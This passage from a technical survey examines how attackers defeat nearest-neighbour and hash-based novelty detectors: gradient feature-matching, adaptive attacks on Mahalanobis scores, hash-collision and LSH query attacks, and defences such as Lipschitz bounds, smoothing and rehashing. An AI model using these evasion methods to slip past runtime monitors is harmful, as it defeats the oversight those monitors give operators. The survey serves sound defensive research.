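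The criticism is strongest against the claim that a detector recognises OOD inputs in general. More limited claims still hold. When a nearest-neighbour detector with exact search raises an alarm, fewer than k keys lie within the threshold distance, as measured by its encoder. Conformal calibration can limit the false-alarm rate if the calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable. If engineers can also justify a minimum distance in feature space between the stored examples and a particular hazard, such as a completely different kind of image, a threshold below that distance catches every instance of the hazard. For other novel inputs, they have only the miss rates measured on particular collections, and a pass shows only that the input's features resemble stored ones.

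## Inputs optimised to resemble stored examples

A retrieval-based detector accepts an input when its features are close enough to stored ones, whatever the input itself looks like. An attacker can therefore alter a novel input until its feature vector is close enough to be accepted. Encoders sometimes produce similar features for novel and normal inputs by accident, as in feature collapse, but an attacker searches for such cases deliberately.

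*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) distinguishes adversarial out-of-distribution inputs, which the detector fails to flag, from adversarial in-distribution inputs, which it wrongly flags as novel.

### The attacker's problem

Let x be an OOD input, φ(x) its normalised feature vector, r_k the distance to the k-th nearest key and τ the threshold. The attacker looks for a change δ that satisfies two conditions:

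‖δ‖ ≤ ε and r_k(φ(x + δ)) ≤ τ.

*HALO* (2025) states the problem in this form for any novelty score. The budget ε limits the size of the change, measured either as the largest change to any pixel value or as the Euclidean length of all the changes together. Pixel values in an ordinary image have 256 levels, so the smallest possible change is 1/255 of the full range. Changing every value by this amount gives a Euclidean length of 0.22 for a 32×32 colour image and 1.52 for a 224×224 one.

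An attack on a classifier can change an image only slightly, because a panda has to remain recognisably a panda for the wrong label to count as an error. An attack on a novelty detector only requires the input to remain out of distribution. An attacker who just wants a meaningless image to pass can therefore alter noise heavily, since the result is still noise. An attacker who wants a particular picture to pass has less freedom to change it.

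### Why gradients make the attack feasible

The gradient of the novelty score shows how a small change to each pixel value would affect the score. An attacker who has the encoder can compute all these effects at once, change each value slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeat.

Tiny changes to many values add up. In a 224 by 224 colour image, an attacker can change all 150,528 values by one brightness step, each in the direction that helps the attack. This moves the score about 310 times as far as a typical change of the same size with random signs, if the gradient's entries are normally distributed and the score is roughly linear over one step. An encoder can therefore cope well with random noise and still be easy to attack.

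The distance to the k-th key is awkward to minimise directly, because a different key may become the k-th nearest after each step. The attacker can avoid this by choosing a fixed target feature vector z* and minimising ‖φ(x + δ) − z*‖². If the search ends at a distance m from the target, the novelty score is at most r_k(z*) + m. The attack therefore succeeds whenever

m ≤ τ − r_k(z*).

In this inequality, k affects which targets an attacker can use and how closely the input must match them. With k = 1, any stored key is a suitable target, even an isolated one from a corrupted picture. Its own score is 0, so with a threshold of 0.40 the attacker can miss it by up to 0.40. With k = 1,000, an isolated key no longer works, because the target needs a thousand stored keys nearby. If the threshold is 0.60 and the target scores 0.45, the attacker can miss by only 0.15.

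An attacker can easily find a target to imitate. The usual threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution (ID) inputs whatever the number of neighbours, k, so nearly any ordinary ID image will do. A larger k rules out unusual targets and requires a closer match, but it does not protect the detector against an attacker who can match features closely.

### Attacks on encoders

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, were among the first to study attacks that start from OOD inputs. They altered these inputs until a classifier confidently assigned them a class of the attacker's choice. The two detectors they tested, ODIN and a classifier trained to be unsure about OOD inputs, caught close to 85% of the unaltered OOD inputs but missed up to 99.8% of the altered ones.

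In *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020) attacked the feature vector rather than the classifier's confidence, so the attack affects every detector that uses that vector. They paired an out-of-distribution image with an in-distribution one and altered the first to minimise the squared distance between the two feature vectors. After each step, they reduced the alteration if it exceeded a set limit.

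The weakness has been attributed to the encoder's compression of the input. If an encoder were a single linear layer, z = Wx, any change η with Wη = 0 would leave the features unchanged. If that layer turned 150,528 pixel values into 512 features, as ResNet-18 does, such changes would fill a space of at least 150,016 dimensions. Real encoders are not linear, but enormous numbers of images must still share a feature vector, because there are 2^1,204,224 possible images of this size and at most 2^16,384 vectors of 512 four-byte numbers.

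Experiments provide evidence that collisions lie within a small distance of particular images and that an attacker can find them, which the count alone doesn't show. Liang and colleagues started from a chest X-ray, a lung scan and random noise, and altered each to match the features of 1,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 categories. For ResNet-18, they limited the Euclidean size of the change to 5 for the two medical images and 20 for the noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this allows typical changes of about 3 and 13 brightness steps per value. For most pictures, the average error in the features was below 0.1% of the largest feature. They also matched noise images to all 12,630 test pictures of a traffic-sign classifier that was over 99% accurate, and most of these matches were just as close.

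They did not test a nearest-neighbour detector on these images, but such a detector could hardly distinguish feature vectors that are almost the same. They tested the Mahalanobis detector on noise images matched to CIFAR-10 pictures. The AUROC was 50.0% when they matched the novelty scores directly, and 46.7% when they instead matched the features from several layers. With feature matching, it fell to 17.9% if the detector also used an optional step that slightly alters each input first, which means the detector usually rated the noise as more familiar than real CIFAR-10 pictures.

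Liang and colleagues report AUROCs near 50% for nine detectors. The only method they failed to break, Certified Certain Uncertainty by Meinke and Hein, models the density of the raw pixels, so the attacker has no compression to exploit. But such models are hard to fit to large images.

They also suggest reconstructing the image from its features. If the features of an X-ray match those of a dog, the reconstruction will show a dog, and comparing it with the X-ray will reveal the attack. They had not tested this. An attacker who knew about the check could also try to keep the reconstruction error small.

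### Larger networks and CLIP

This weakness persists with better encoders, although they improve ordinary detection. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked a large vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. He altered 128 CIFAR-10 images so that they would pass as familiar, changing no pixel value by more than one brightness step.

| Novelty score | AUROC before the attack | AUROC after the attack |
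|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.28% | 27.48% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.11% | 71.84% |
| CLIP with class names | 94.68% | below 10% |

The CLIP detector compares a picture with the names of the normal classes and the expected novel ones. It performed well on unaltered pictures but was the least robust of the four detectors.

The relative Mahalanobis score was the most robust, but its advantage depended on the task. When Fort used pictures of house numbers as the novel inputs, a far-OOD test, the attack lowered AUROC from 97.19% to 43.22% for the relative score and from 99.40% to 34.47% for the ordinary one. His attack was simple, with 30 steps and an arbitrarily chosen step size, so a better one might lower AUROC further.

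The attack was much weaker when it could change fewer pixels. The network enlarges the small CIFAR pictures to 384 by 384 pixels, and Fort altered the enlarged versions, which have 442,368 values. When he altered the original 3,072 values instead, in a test with 32 pictures, the AUROC fell only to 93.11% for the Mahalanobis score and 90.13% for the relative score. A system that accepts only small pictures may therefore be harder to attack under a given limit on the change to each pixel, but most cameras produce large ones.

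### Attacks on Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Some researchers hoped that looking up nearest neighbours would defend against adversarial inputs. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), Papernot and McDaniel proposed a classifier that finds an input's nearest stored examples at every layer of a network. It gives each prediction a credibility score, which is low if unusually many of these neighbours belong to other classes. To fool it, an attacker has to craft an input that lies near examples of the wrong class throughout the network.

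Papernot and McDaniel tested an attack designed against their own method. For each picture, they found the input from another class whose first-layer features were closest, and altered the picture to match those features. Some of the altered pictures fooled the classifier, but these were either ambiguous or showed the other class, so people would have had trouble with them too. This suggested that an attacker could fool the classifier only by changing what the picture showed.

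Within a year, *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) introduced a stronger attack that used gradients against neighbour search and reduced the method's accuracy on handwritten digits to 17.44%. The attack could change each pixel by up to 20% of the brightness range. According to *AdvKnn* (2019), the attack works by moving the input towards the centre of a group of training examples from another class. This target also suits a large k, because many keys lie near such a centre. *AdvKnn* itself approximates gradients by fitting a differentiable module to the distribution of nearest neighbours.

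These attacks targeted the predicted class rather than a novelty alarm, so 17.44% is not a miss rate. They show that neighbour search does not prevent gradient-based attacks, even though the search itself has no useful gradient.

### Oblivious and adaptive attackers

A detector may catch every oblivious attack, in which the attacker ignores the detector, but no adaptive attacks, in which the attacker designs the input to pass it. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) showed this for the Mahalanobis detector.

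His attack differs from the problem stated above in that it starts from an ID image and changes it by at least a given amount, while the classifier still assigns the original, correct label. The result can be an image that people no longer recognise but the classifier labels with full confidence. In a pilot, five people recognised 85% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures but only 8% of the most heavily altered ones. The experiment therefore shows that unrecognisable images can pass, but not how small a change would disguise a given OOD input.

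In the oblivious version of this attack on a ResNet-18, MSP and the energy score flagged none of the images. The Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them, with a false-alarm rate of 5% on separate clean pictures. It flagged only 70% of real OOD pictures of house numbers.

The adaptive version adds one term to the attacker's objective and minimises

classification loss + λ · Mahalanobis distance,

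where λ sets how much weight the distance gets. The table gives the results for altered images at a Euclidean distance of about 12 from the originals.

| λ | Images that keep their label | Flagged by the attacked detector | Flagged by a detector fitted on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (oblivious) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 0% |
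| 1 | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Putting a very small weight on the distance to stored examples let the attack evade detection entirely without making it any worse at its other aim, keeping the label. It failed to keep the label only when the weight was much larger.

Borji's experiment suggests that an attacker doesn't need the detector's stored summary, since the second detector had different means and covariances. But the second detector used the same encoder, whose gradients the attacker had, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker can succeed without access to the encoder. It therefore doesn't fully support Borji's conclusion that the attacker only needs to know that the system uses a feature-distance detector.

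A nearest-neighbour detector based on cosine similarity flagged none of the basic images, although it falsely flagged 5% of clean images. Borji explains that the altered images kept a high cosine similarity to the training features. Even so, their Mahalanobis distance can be large. Suppose the mean of a class is (10, 0), and its features have variance 4 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. An input at (10, 1) is only 6 degrees from the mean, so its cosine similarity to the mean is high. But its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1/0.01 = 100, because normal inputs vary very little in that direction.

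The Mahalanobis detector's success against the oblivious attack also depended on the network. On a small vision transformer, it flagged 1% of the images with the smallest changes and 50% of those with the largest. At the distance used for the adaptive attack, it flagged 43%. The adaptive attack again reduced detection to zero without losing any labels.

One detector, with a separate covariance matrix for each class, at first seemed to resist the adaptive attack because it flagged every adaptive image. But Borji had set its threshold on the same data he used to fit the detector, and it also flagged 77% of new clean images. With a properly set threshold, it flagged none of the adaptive images. Tests of a detector against attacks should therefore also measure its false-alarm rate.

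The study is limited because it has one author and relies mainly on small pictures. The ImageNet test used photographs from only ten classes, and the detection rates Borji gives for it come from the oblivious attack. Still, one would expect the adaptive result, since the Mahalanobis distance has a simple gradient.

### What the attacker has to know

In most of these experiments, the attacker had full access to the network and could compute exact gradients. An attacker with less access has two main options. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the input on a substitute network and hopes it also works on the real one. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the system and learns from its answers.

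An attacker who can't compute the gradient can estimate it through queries if the system returns a score. The attacker changes one pixel value at a time and sees how the score changes. This takes 3,072 queries per step for a CIFAR image and 150,528 for a 224 by 224 pixel image, although better estimation methods need fewer. Sehwag and colleagues report a successful attack on a commercial content-moderation service with access only to its output probabilities. If a detector reveals only whether it raised an alarm, each answer gives the attacker less information.

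There is less evidence on whether these inputs transfer to other networks. When Borji showed a second network the images he had made for ResNet-18, it gave 50% of them the original label. In the ImageNet test, the figure was 10% and fell to zero for larger changes. This means his images were quite specific to one network, but the figures measure only whether another classifier keeps the label, not whether another detector fails to flag the image.

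Keeping the encoder secret is probably more important than keeping the store secret. An attacker can use any normal picture as a target, whether or not it is in the store. If the encoder is public, such as CLIP or DINOv2, the attacker can download it and compute exact gradients.

The clearest evidence that a secret store can help comes from a different task, trying to correct the labels of attacked pictures. In *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) find a picture's 50 nearest neighbours in a collection of web images, then average the classifier's predictions for those neighbours. The largest collection held 50 billion images, but the best results came from one billion images whose hashtags matched ImageNet's classes.

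Against an attacker who ignored the defence, the defence raised accuracy from 3.8% to 46.2%. Accuracy reached 58.7% when the attacker had used a different network. On clean pictures, the defence lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 68.1%. Accuracy under attack rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the collection doubled.

Dubey and colleagues designed two attacks on their own defence. One tries to make the classifier wrong about the neighbours as well as the picture. The other pushes the picture's feature vector away from its current neighbours, which is how one would make a novelty detector raise false alarms. When the attacker had the network and the complete image collection, the defence gave only limited protection. In further tests of the second attack, the attacker had the network but a different or smaller collection. The defence worked well when the attacker's and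 defender's collections shared few images, but weakened quickly as the overlap grew.

This seems to conflict with Borji's result, in which a detector fitted on other data offered no protection. The aims of the attacks may explain the difference. An attacker needs to know a picture's stored neighbours to push it away from them, but not to move it towards normal data in general. Keeping the stored examples secret may therefore protect better against deliberate false alarms than against novel inputs disguised as normal, although nobody in these studies tested that directly.

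### A guaranteed alarm

A mathematical bound can rule out better attacks, which tests against known attacks can't do. If an attack moves the feature vector from z to z′, a distance m, the distance to the k-th nearest key changes by at most m.

1. At least k keys lie within r_k(z′) of z′.
2. By the triangle inequality, each of these keys lies within r_k(z′) + m of z.
3. So at least k keys lie within that distance of z, which means that r_k(z) ≤ r_k(z′) + m.

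The new score is therefore at least r_k(z) − m. This holds for every k.

It remains to limit m. An encoder has Lipschitz constant Λ if changing the input by a distance of ε never moves the feature vector by more than Λε. An alarm is then guaranteed for every altered version of x within the budget if

r_k(φ(x)) > τ + Λε.

By the same argument, an input whose score is at most τ − Λε can't cause a false alarm within the budget.

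Suppose the threshold is 0.50, an OOD picture scores 0.90 and Λ is 1.5. If the attacker can change every value of a 32 by 32 colour picture by one brightness step, ε is 0.22 and Λε is 0.33. The score can't fall below 0.57, so the picture is certain to be flagged. With two steps per value, Λε is 0.65 and detection is no longer guaranteed. The guarantee covers values of ε up to 0.40/1.5, or 0.27. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, even one step per value makes ε 1.52, so Λ would have to be below 0.26 to guarantee detection.

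The guarantee still holds if the detector uses a hashed search and then checks true distances, because missing a neighbour can only raise the score. A detector that stores only hash codes needs a different analysis, because an attacker can try to make an input whose code matches a stored one.

### Why real bounds are loose

A valid Λ is easy to calculate for a deep network, but a small one is hard to find. The simplest method multiplies together the largest stretch factor of each layer. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but the method gives 4. With 18 layers that each stretch some direction by a factor of 2, it gives 262,144. In the example above, the guarantee would cover a budget of about 0.0000015, far less than one brightness step in a single pixel value.

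Normalisation can also make the bound useless. If all feature vectors have a length of at least R, dividing them by their length multiplies the constant by at most 1/R. But when a vector is very short, as with a plain picture that barely activates the network, a tiny change to the image can turn it in a completely different direction.

Some encoders have no useful constant Λ. Liang and colleagues matched X-rays to ordinary photographs in a ResNet-18 within a budget of 5, so no valid guarantee for that encoder can cover that budget on those images. A very small Λ isn't sufficient for detection, because an encoder that gives every input the same vector has Λ = 0 but can't distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

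Averaging the novelty score over many noisy copies of the input limits how much a change to the input can alter the score, and calculating this limit requires no analysis of the network's layers. If the score lies between 0 and B and the noise in each pixel value is normal with standard deviation σ, the average changes by at most B/(σ√(2π)) per unit of change in the input. Non-negative feature vectors of length 1 are at most 1.41 apart, so B is 1.41. For σ = 0.25, the average changes by at most 2.26 per unit, so a margin of 0.40 between the average score and the threshold withstands any input change of size up to 0.18, slightly less than one brightness step in every value of a 32 by 32 picture.

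That is a real improvement over 0.0000015, but noise this strong typically moves each value by about 64 of the 255 steps, so the encoder has to produce useful features from badly degraded pictures. The detector must also run the encoder many times per input, and the average of those runs is only an estimate. Smoothing did not stop Borji's attack, which makes changes far larger than such a guarantee would cover. His smoothed classifier kept its label on nearly all of the most heavily altered images.

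### Provably robust monitors

Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, uses bounds for the opposite purpose, to prevent false alarms. He starts from the activation-pattern monitor, which records which neurons are on and off for each training image. On a laboratory race track, small changes in lighting produced patterns the monitor had not stored.

The robust version stores every pattern that a slightly altered training image could produce. It works as follows:

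1. The engineers choose a limit Δ on how far each input value may change. They can also apply the limit to the outputs of an inner layer.
2. For each training image, a program calculates a range that is certain to contain each monitored neuron's value after any such change.
3. If the whole range lies above the neuron's cut-off, the stored bit is 1. If none of it does, the bit is 0. Otherwise the monitor accepts either value.

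The monitor is built so that no input within Δ of a training image can trigger an alarm. In a laboratory evaluation that Cheng calls preliminary, this reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%, and the monitor still detected unfamiliar conditions such as darkness, a construction site or ice on the track at roughly the same rate as before.

The proof does not protect against novel inputs disguised as familiar ones, and may even make them easier to construct. If 10 neurons are undecided for one training image, the monitor accepts 1,024 patterns because of that image, and an attacker needs to produce only one of them.

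Loose ranges make this worse. Cheng's implementation tracks a separate range for each neuron and ignores how their outputs vary together. Suppose two neurons both output x, and a third subtracts one from the other. The third neuron's output is always 0, but if x can vary between −0.1 and 0.1, the calculated range runs from −0.2 to 0.2. The monitor then treats the third neuron as undecided, even though its output never changes. This may be one reason some of the monitors Cheng tried had no false alarms but hardly ever raised an alarm.

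### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked examples to the training data so that the network learns to resist small changes. This should make the encoder's features more stable and harder to manipulate, but the attacked examples are usually made only from ID inputs. Sehwag and colleagues found that, on networks trained this way, attacks starting from OOD inputs produced the attacker's chosen class up to four times as often as attacks starting from ID inputs.

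Borji's adaptive attack also worked on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, which kept 45% accuracy under a standard small-change attack. With λ = 0.001, Mahalanobis detection again fell from 100% to 0%. This is a severe test because his changes are much larger than those the network had trained on. It doesn't show how well detection with the same encoder would work against inputs disguised with only small changes.

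The kind of change matters as well as its size. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, altered the style of pictures, such as the vividness of colours or the sharpness of outlines, while keeping their content. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained ImageNet model to 1.25%. The pixels changed a great deal, but the features moved about as far as in ordinary small-change attacks, or less. Robustness to changes within a pixel budget, whether trained or certified, is therefore weak evidence of robustness to such attacks.

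An obvious improvement is to train on attacked OOD inputs too. Liang and colleagues doubt that this can work, because there are far more kinds of OOD input than anyone could collect. But Sehwag and colleagues found that adding a small number of attacked OOD examples to training increased robustness, even against OOD collections they had left out.

The choice of outliers used in adversarial training seems to matter. *RODEO* (2025) argues that they should be varied and close to the normal data, yet clearly different in meaning. It generates such outliers and trains a classifier to separate them from normal inputs under attack. *HALO* also trains with a collection of outliers. It aims to resist both novel inputs disguised as familiar ones and familiar inputs altered to cause false alarms, while keeping the classifier accurate. Like other training on sample outliers, these methods may protect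 less well against novel inputs unlike those samples.

### Ensembles and worst-case scores

An ensemble forces the attacker to fool several detectors with one change. Fort averaged the scores of two networks and attacked the average. The Mahalanobis AUROC under attack was 68.67%, compared with 56.14% and 54.94% for the networks separately. With the relative score, it was 78.64%, compared with 69.82% and 68.53%. (The paper gives the ensemble's loss in the second case as 9.05 points, but its own figures differ by 19.05.)

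These gains were measured with the attacker limited to changes of one brightness step. An attacker allowed larger changes can evade all the detectors at once. When Borji attacked a detector on the last layer of features, a second detector on an earlier layer still flagged 22% of the images, but when he optimised against both, neither flagged any. Both detectors used the same network, and he did not test whether detectors on separate networks would be harder to fool.

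*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) has the detector itself search through small changes to each input and use the highest novelty score it finds. The method relies on the observation that novelty scores tend to be more stable around in-distribution inputs than around out-of-distribution ones. The paper recommends using an adversarially trained network.

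The method aims at better detection in general, but in principle it could also undo an attack. If the attacker moved an input by at most ε and the detector searches everything within ε of the result, the search region includes the original input, so the highest score in it is at least the original score. Suppose the original OOD input scored 0.90. If the highest scores around normal inputs rarely exceed 0.70, a threshold of 0.70 catches the disguised input. If an unstable encoder lets scores around normal inputs reach 1.00, the threshold has to be so high that the disguised input may pass. The detector's gradient search may also miss the highest score, and an adaptive attacker can look for disguised inputs around which the search fails.

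## Attacks on the hash functions and on the store

An attacker who can't give an input the features of a normal one may still find a weakness in the hash functions or the store. With ACE and Bloom filters, a hash collision alone makes an input look familiar, because these methods can't measure true distances. An LSH index that keeps its keys' feature vectors measures true distances after a collision, so the collision alone isn't enough.

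### Collisions in count arrays

With its usual settings, ACE has 50 arrays and 15 bits per hash value, so it uses 750 random hyperplanes, given by vectors w₁ to w₇₅₀. Let x be the feature vector of a stored input and sᵢ the sign of wᵢ·x. Another vector q has the same hash values as x in every array if

sᵢ(wᵢ·q) > 0 for i = 1, ..., 750.

ACE then reads the same counters for q as for x and gives both exactly the same score.

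These are linear inequalities in q, so anyone who knows the hyperplanes can look for solutions. Every positive multiple of x is a solution, because multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change the signs of its projections. If ACE works directly on records of network traffic, for example, a record with every feature multiplied by 100 gets the same score as the original. A separate check on the vector's length catches such records.

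Other solutions point in a different direction from x. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, at least 1,298 independent directions are parallel to all 750 hyperplanes, and moving x along them changes none of the products wᵢ·x. If v is a combination of these directions, perpendicular to x and ten times as long, then x + v is 84 degrees from x but has the same score. Two vectors at that angle normally have a probability below 0.0001 of sharing a given hash value. Random changes are very unlikely to produce such a vector, because a random rotation crosses one of the hyperplanes about every quarter of a degree.

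The attacker still has to find an image with suitable features. ResNet-50's features are never negative, so no image can produce a solution that contains negative values. But the attacker can use a gradient search to reduce the total amount by which an image's features violate the inequalities, and doesn't have to satisfy all of them. In the earlier highway and tunnel example, a highway picture scores 1,539 and the threshold is 992. Matching that picture in the 33 arrays where its counters are highest is enough, which leaves 495 inequalities to satisfy.

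A distance check stops this attack, because x + v is far from every key it collides with. But the detector then has to store the vectors, which for a million ResNet-50 keys take over 2,000 times as much memory as ACE's counters. The attacker can also slow the detector down with inputs that share buckets with very many keys, since the detector has to measure the distance to each one.

Keeping the hyperplanes secret adds almost no overhead, but the scores can reveal them. ACE's score can change only when the feature vector crosses a hyperplane, so an attacker who can submit any vector and see its score can search for the crossing points. In 2,048 dimensions, 2,047 independent points determine a hyperplane. If each point takes 20 queries to locate, recovering one hyperplane takes about 41,000 queries. Returning an alarm instead of the score reveals less about the hyperplanes but makes the detector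 harder to debug.

### Making an LSH index miss a familiar input

A distance check does not prevent the opposite error, in which the lookup misses a nearby key. Kapralov and colleagues show how an attacker can search for inputs that cause this error, using only the answers to earlier queries. Their attack applies to binary codes hashed by bit sampling, where a query and a key share a bucket in a table if they agree at every position the table samples.

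Suppose the store holds a 10-bit code z and no other key nearby. The lookup should find any key within r = 2 bits of the query and may return keys up to cr = 4 bits away. The index has four tables, which sample positions {1, 4, 7}, {2, 4, 9}, {3, 5, 7} and {5, 8, 10}. The attacker knows z but not these positions.

The attacker starts with a copy of z and flips random bits, say 6, 4, 9 and 5, running a lookup after each flip. The lookup finds z after the first three flips and nothing after the fourth, so every table that still matched after the third flip must sample position 5. The attacker goes back to z, flips bit 5, and then flips bits 8 and 4. The lookup fails after the flip at 4. The attacker then goes back to z and flips only bits 4 and 5, and no table matches the resulting code. Of the 45 codes that differ from z in two bits, this is the only one that the lookup misses.

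The general attack works the same way, with a binary search to save queries:

1. The attacker picks an isolated key z, with every other key at least 2cr away. Any query within cr of z then has only two possible answers, z or nothing.
2. The attacker starts at a random code q, at a distance of r − t from z, where t = 2e²(λ + 1). Here λ is the factor by which the number of tables exceeds n^ρ, with n the number of keys. With a probability of at least one half, at most t tables match q and z.
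3. The attacker flips more bits in a copy of q, always moving away from z, until the copy is cr away. The lookup very probably returns nothing for this copy.
4. A binary search between q and the copy finds a single bit whose flip makes the lookup fail.
5. The attacker flips that bit in q, so at least one more table stops matching.
6. The attacker repeats steps 3 to 5 until the lookup of q itself returns nothing. This takes at most t rounds of one bit each, so q is still within r of z.

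Each round takes about log(cr) queries. The probability δ that the index misses a given near key falls exponentially as λ grows, so the number of rounds is proportional to log(1/δ). The attack therefore takes O(log(cr) · log(1/δ)) queries, while random sampling takes about 1/δ. If engineers reduce δ from one in a thousand to one in a million, random sampling takes a thousand times as many queries and this attack about twice as many. Each run succeeds with probability at least 1/4 − 1/n.

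No real system comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions. One of them requires n^(1/8) to be at least 8e²(λ + 1), which means more than 100 trillion keys. Two others then require codes of almost 900 million bits. The theorem shows how the attack scales, but experiments are needed to find out whether it works on a real index.

Kapralov and colleagues ran the attack on up to 10,000 points at a time, including handwritten digits, records of website visits and descriptions of mushrooms. On random codes it worked well, and for all but the smallest values of λ it needed far fewer queries than random sampling. But on most of the datasets, it reliably made the lookup fail only at distances much larger than r, where returning nothing may be correct. One reason is that real data may contain no key as isolated as the theorem assumes.

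This attack makes the lookup miss a stored neighbour, so in a novelty detector it causes a false alarm rather than a missed novelty. False alarms could still stop a robot or teach its operators to ignore alarms. Rare but normal inputs are again the most exposed. The attacker doesn't need to see which key the lookup returned, because near an isolated key, whether an alarm goes off gives the same information. But the attacker has to control individual bits of the code, which is much harder when an encoder computes the code from a picture.

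### Defending the index

The simplest defence is to use more tables. In the experiments, the attack stopped finding errors within r at fairly modest values of λ, and Kapralov and colleagues suggest that raising λ may be enough. Memory and hashing time grow in proportion to the number of tables. Some variants of LSH never miss a near key, but they don't guarantee a time limit against an attacker who searches for slow queries.

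Engineers can also redraw the hash functions regularly, after which the inputs an attacker has found are no more likely to fail than any others. Rehashing the earlier index of a million ResNet-50 keys in 277 tables takes about 20 trillion multiplications, as many as 10,000 full scans. If hashing runs as fast as the scans of Sun and colleagues did, this takes about half a minute, plus the time to rebuild the tables. ACE can't redraw its hash functions this way, because it would have to count the inputs again and it has discarded them.

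Another defence keeps many independent copies of the index and answers each query from a few copies chosen at random. Its full guarantee requires a number of copies proportional to d · log(1/δ), where d is the length of the codes, so 300-bit codes can increase memory use several hundredfold. Kapralov and colleagues tested it on random codes with far less memory. It resisted the attack better than a plain index with as many hash functions, and often better than one with more. When they repeated the attacker's queries 100 times, few queries failed at least half the time.

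Differential privacy hides the hash functions by adding random noise to the answers. In the tested version, the detector samples some copies, counts how many found a key and how many did not, and adds noise to both counts before comparing them. The noise makes it hard to learn anything about a single copy, but it also causes errors. If ten sampled copies all find the key, noise of the strength tested still produces the answer "nothing" about 8% of the time. In the experiment, this defence missed near keys considerably more often than a plain index did, although the attacker's queries were less likely to fail again when repeated. In theory, the number of copies needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries, so withstanding 100 times as many queries takes about ten times as many copies.

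A limit on queries would have to be very strict to stop this attack. With the experiments' default settings, r = 30 and cr = 60, the attack takes at most 30 rounds of about eight lookups, or about 240 in total. A detector that checks 20 pictures a second makes that many lookups in 12 seconds of normal use. Limits are more practical for an online service, but they also slow down honest heavy users, and an attacker may get around them by opening several accounts.

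### Bloom filters under adaptive queries

The most important error in a Bloom filter is mistaking a new item for a familiar one. With seven hash functions and ten bits per stored item, this happens to about one new item in 122. An attacker with a copy of the filter can therefore find such an item in about 122 attempts, without sending any queries. An attacker without a copy can submit random items until the filter accepts one as familiar. No filter with this error rate can prevent that, but a secure filter should not let the attacker do better than chance.

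Naor and Yogev made this precise in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (2015). In their definition, the attacker chooses the n items to store, and the filter then draws its secret random values. The attacker submits up to t queries, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers. Finally, the attacker names an item that is neither stored nor already queried, and wins if the filter accepts it. The filter is secure if no attacker wins with probability above ε.

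Naor and Yogev proved that, against attackers with limited computing power, a secure filter that saves memory exists if and only if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to invert, and most of cryptography assumes that they exist. The construction encrypts each item before hashing it, so that the items an attacker chooses look random to the filter. This adds one encryption per item, and the key must stay secret. Against attackers with unlimited computing power and at most t queries, a filter of O(n log(1/ε) + t) bits is enough, a bound that grows with the number of queries the filter must withstand.

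This guarantee doesn't carry over to filters that recognise similar inputs. Encrypting the inputs first would map two nearly identical pictures to unrelated values, so the filter would recognise only exact repeats. Engineers could instead apply the encryption after a locality-sensitive hash. That hides which bits of the filter an input uses, but two inputs with the same hash value still use the same bits, so an attacker who knows the locality-sensitive hash can make an input that collides with a stored one as easily as before.

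### Attacks on learned hash functions

A learned hash function is a neural network whose outputs the system rounds to bits, so an attacker can use gradients to attack it. To match a 64-bit code, the attacker only needs 64 outputs with the right sign, rather than the right values needed to match a feature vector.

The experiments below tested attacks on image retrieval, not novelty detection. A retrieval system returns the closest stored images however far away they are, whereas a novelty detector raises an alarm if they are too far away. A successful attack on retrieval therefore shows that the attack changed which images are closest, but does not always show that they are close enough to prevent an alarm.

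*DiffHash* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) alters query pictures so that their hash codes move towards the code of a chosen target. A language model describes the target in words, a small network turns the description into a code, and an image generator adjusts its internal representation of the query picture until the hash matches. On the MS-COCO photographs, the attack raised mean average precision, measured here by how highly the system ranked images that share a label with the target, from 20–24% to 59–62%. Longer codes gave no consistent protection, and on another collection the attack reached 69.13% with 16 bits and 77.62% with 64.

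The defence closest to a novelty detector comes from Xiao, Wang and Gao (2023), in *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval*. It rejects a query if the query fails any of three checks:

1. The average Hamming distance to the closest stored codes is too large.
2. The network's outputs before rounding are suspiciously close to +1 and −1, as they tend to be after an attack that aims at a particular code.
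3. Blurring the picture changes the network's outputs too much.

The first check, a nearest-neighbour novelty score, hardly helped against attacks that aimed at a particular code. Adding it to the blur check raised the detection rate for these attacks by 0.7 percentage points on average, while adding the second check raised it by 13.8. This is to be expected, since a picture with the code of a normal image is close to stored codes.

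With all three checks and a 5% false alarm rate, the system missed at most 1.3% of these attacks on four datasets when the attacker ignored the defence. Xiao and colleagues then attacked all three checks at once. Detection fell to about 40%, but only about 45% of the attempts achieved the attacker's aims. If those attempts were detected at the same rate, about 27% of all attempts both worked and escaped detection. The third check requires a second retrieval for every query. The team also tried adversarial training, which greatly reduced accuracy.

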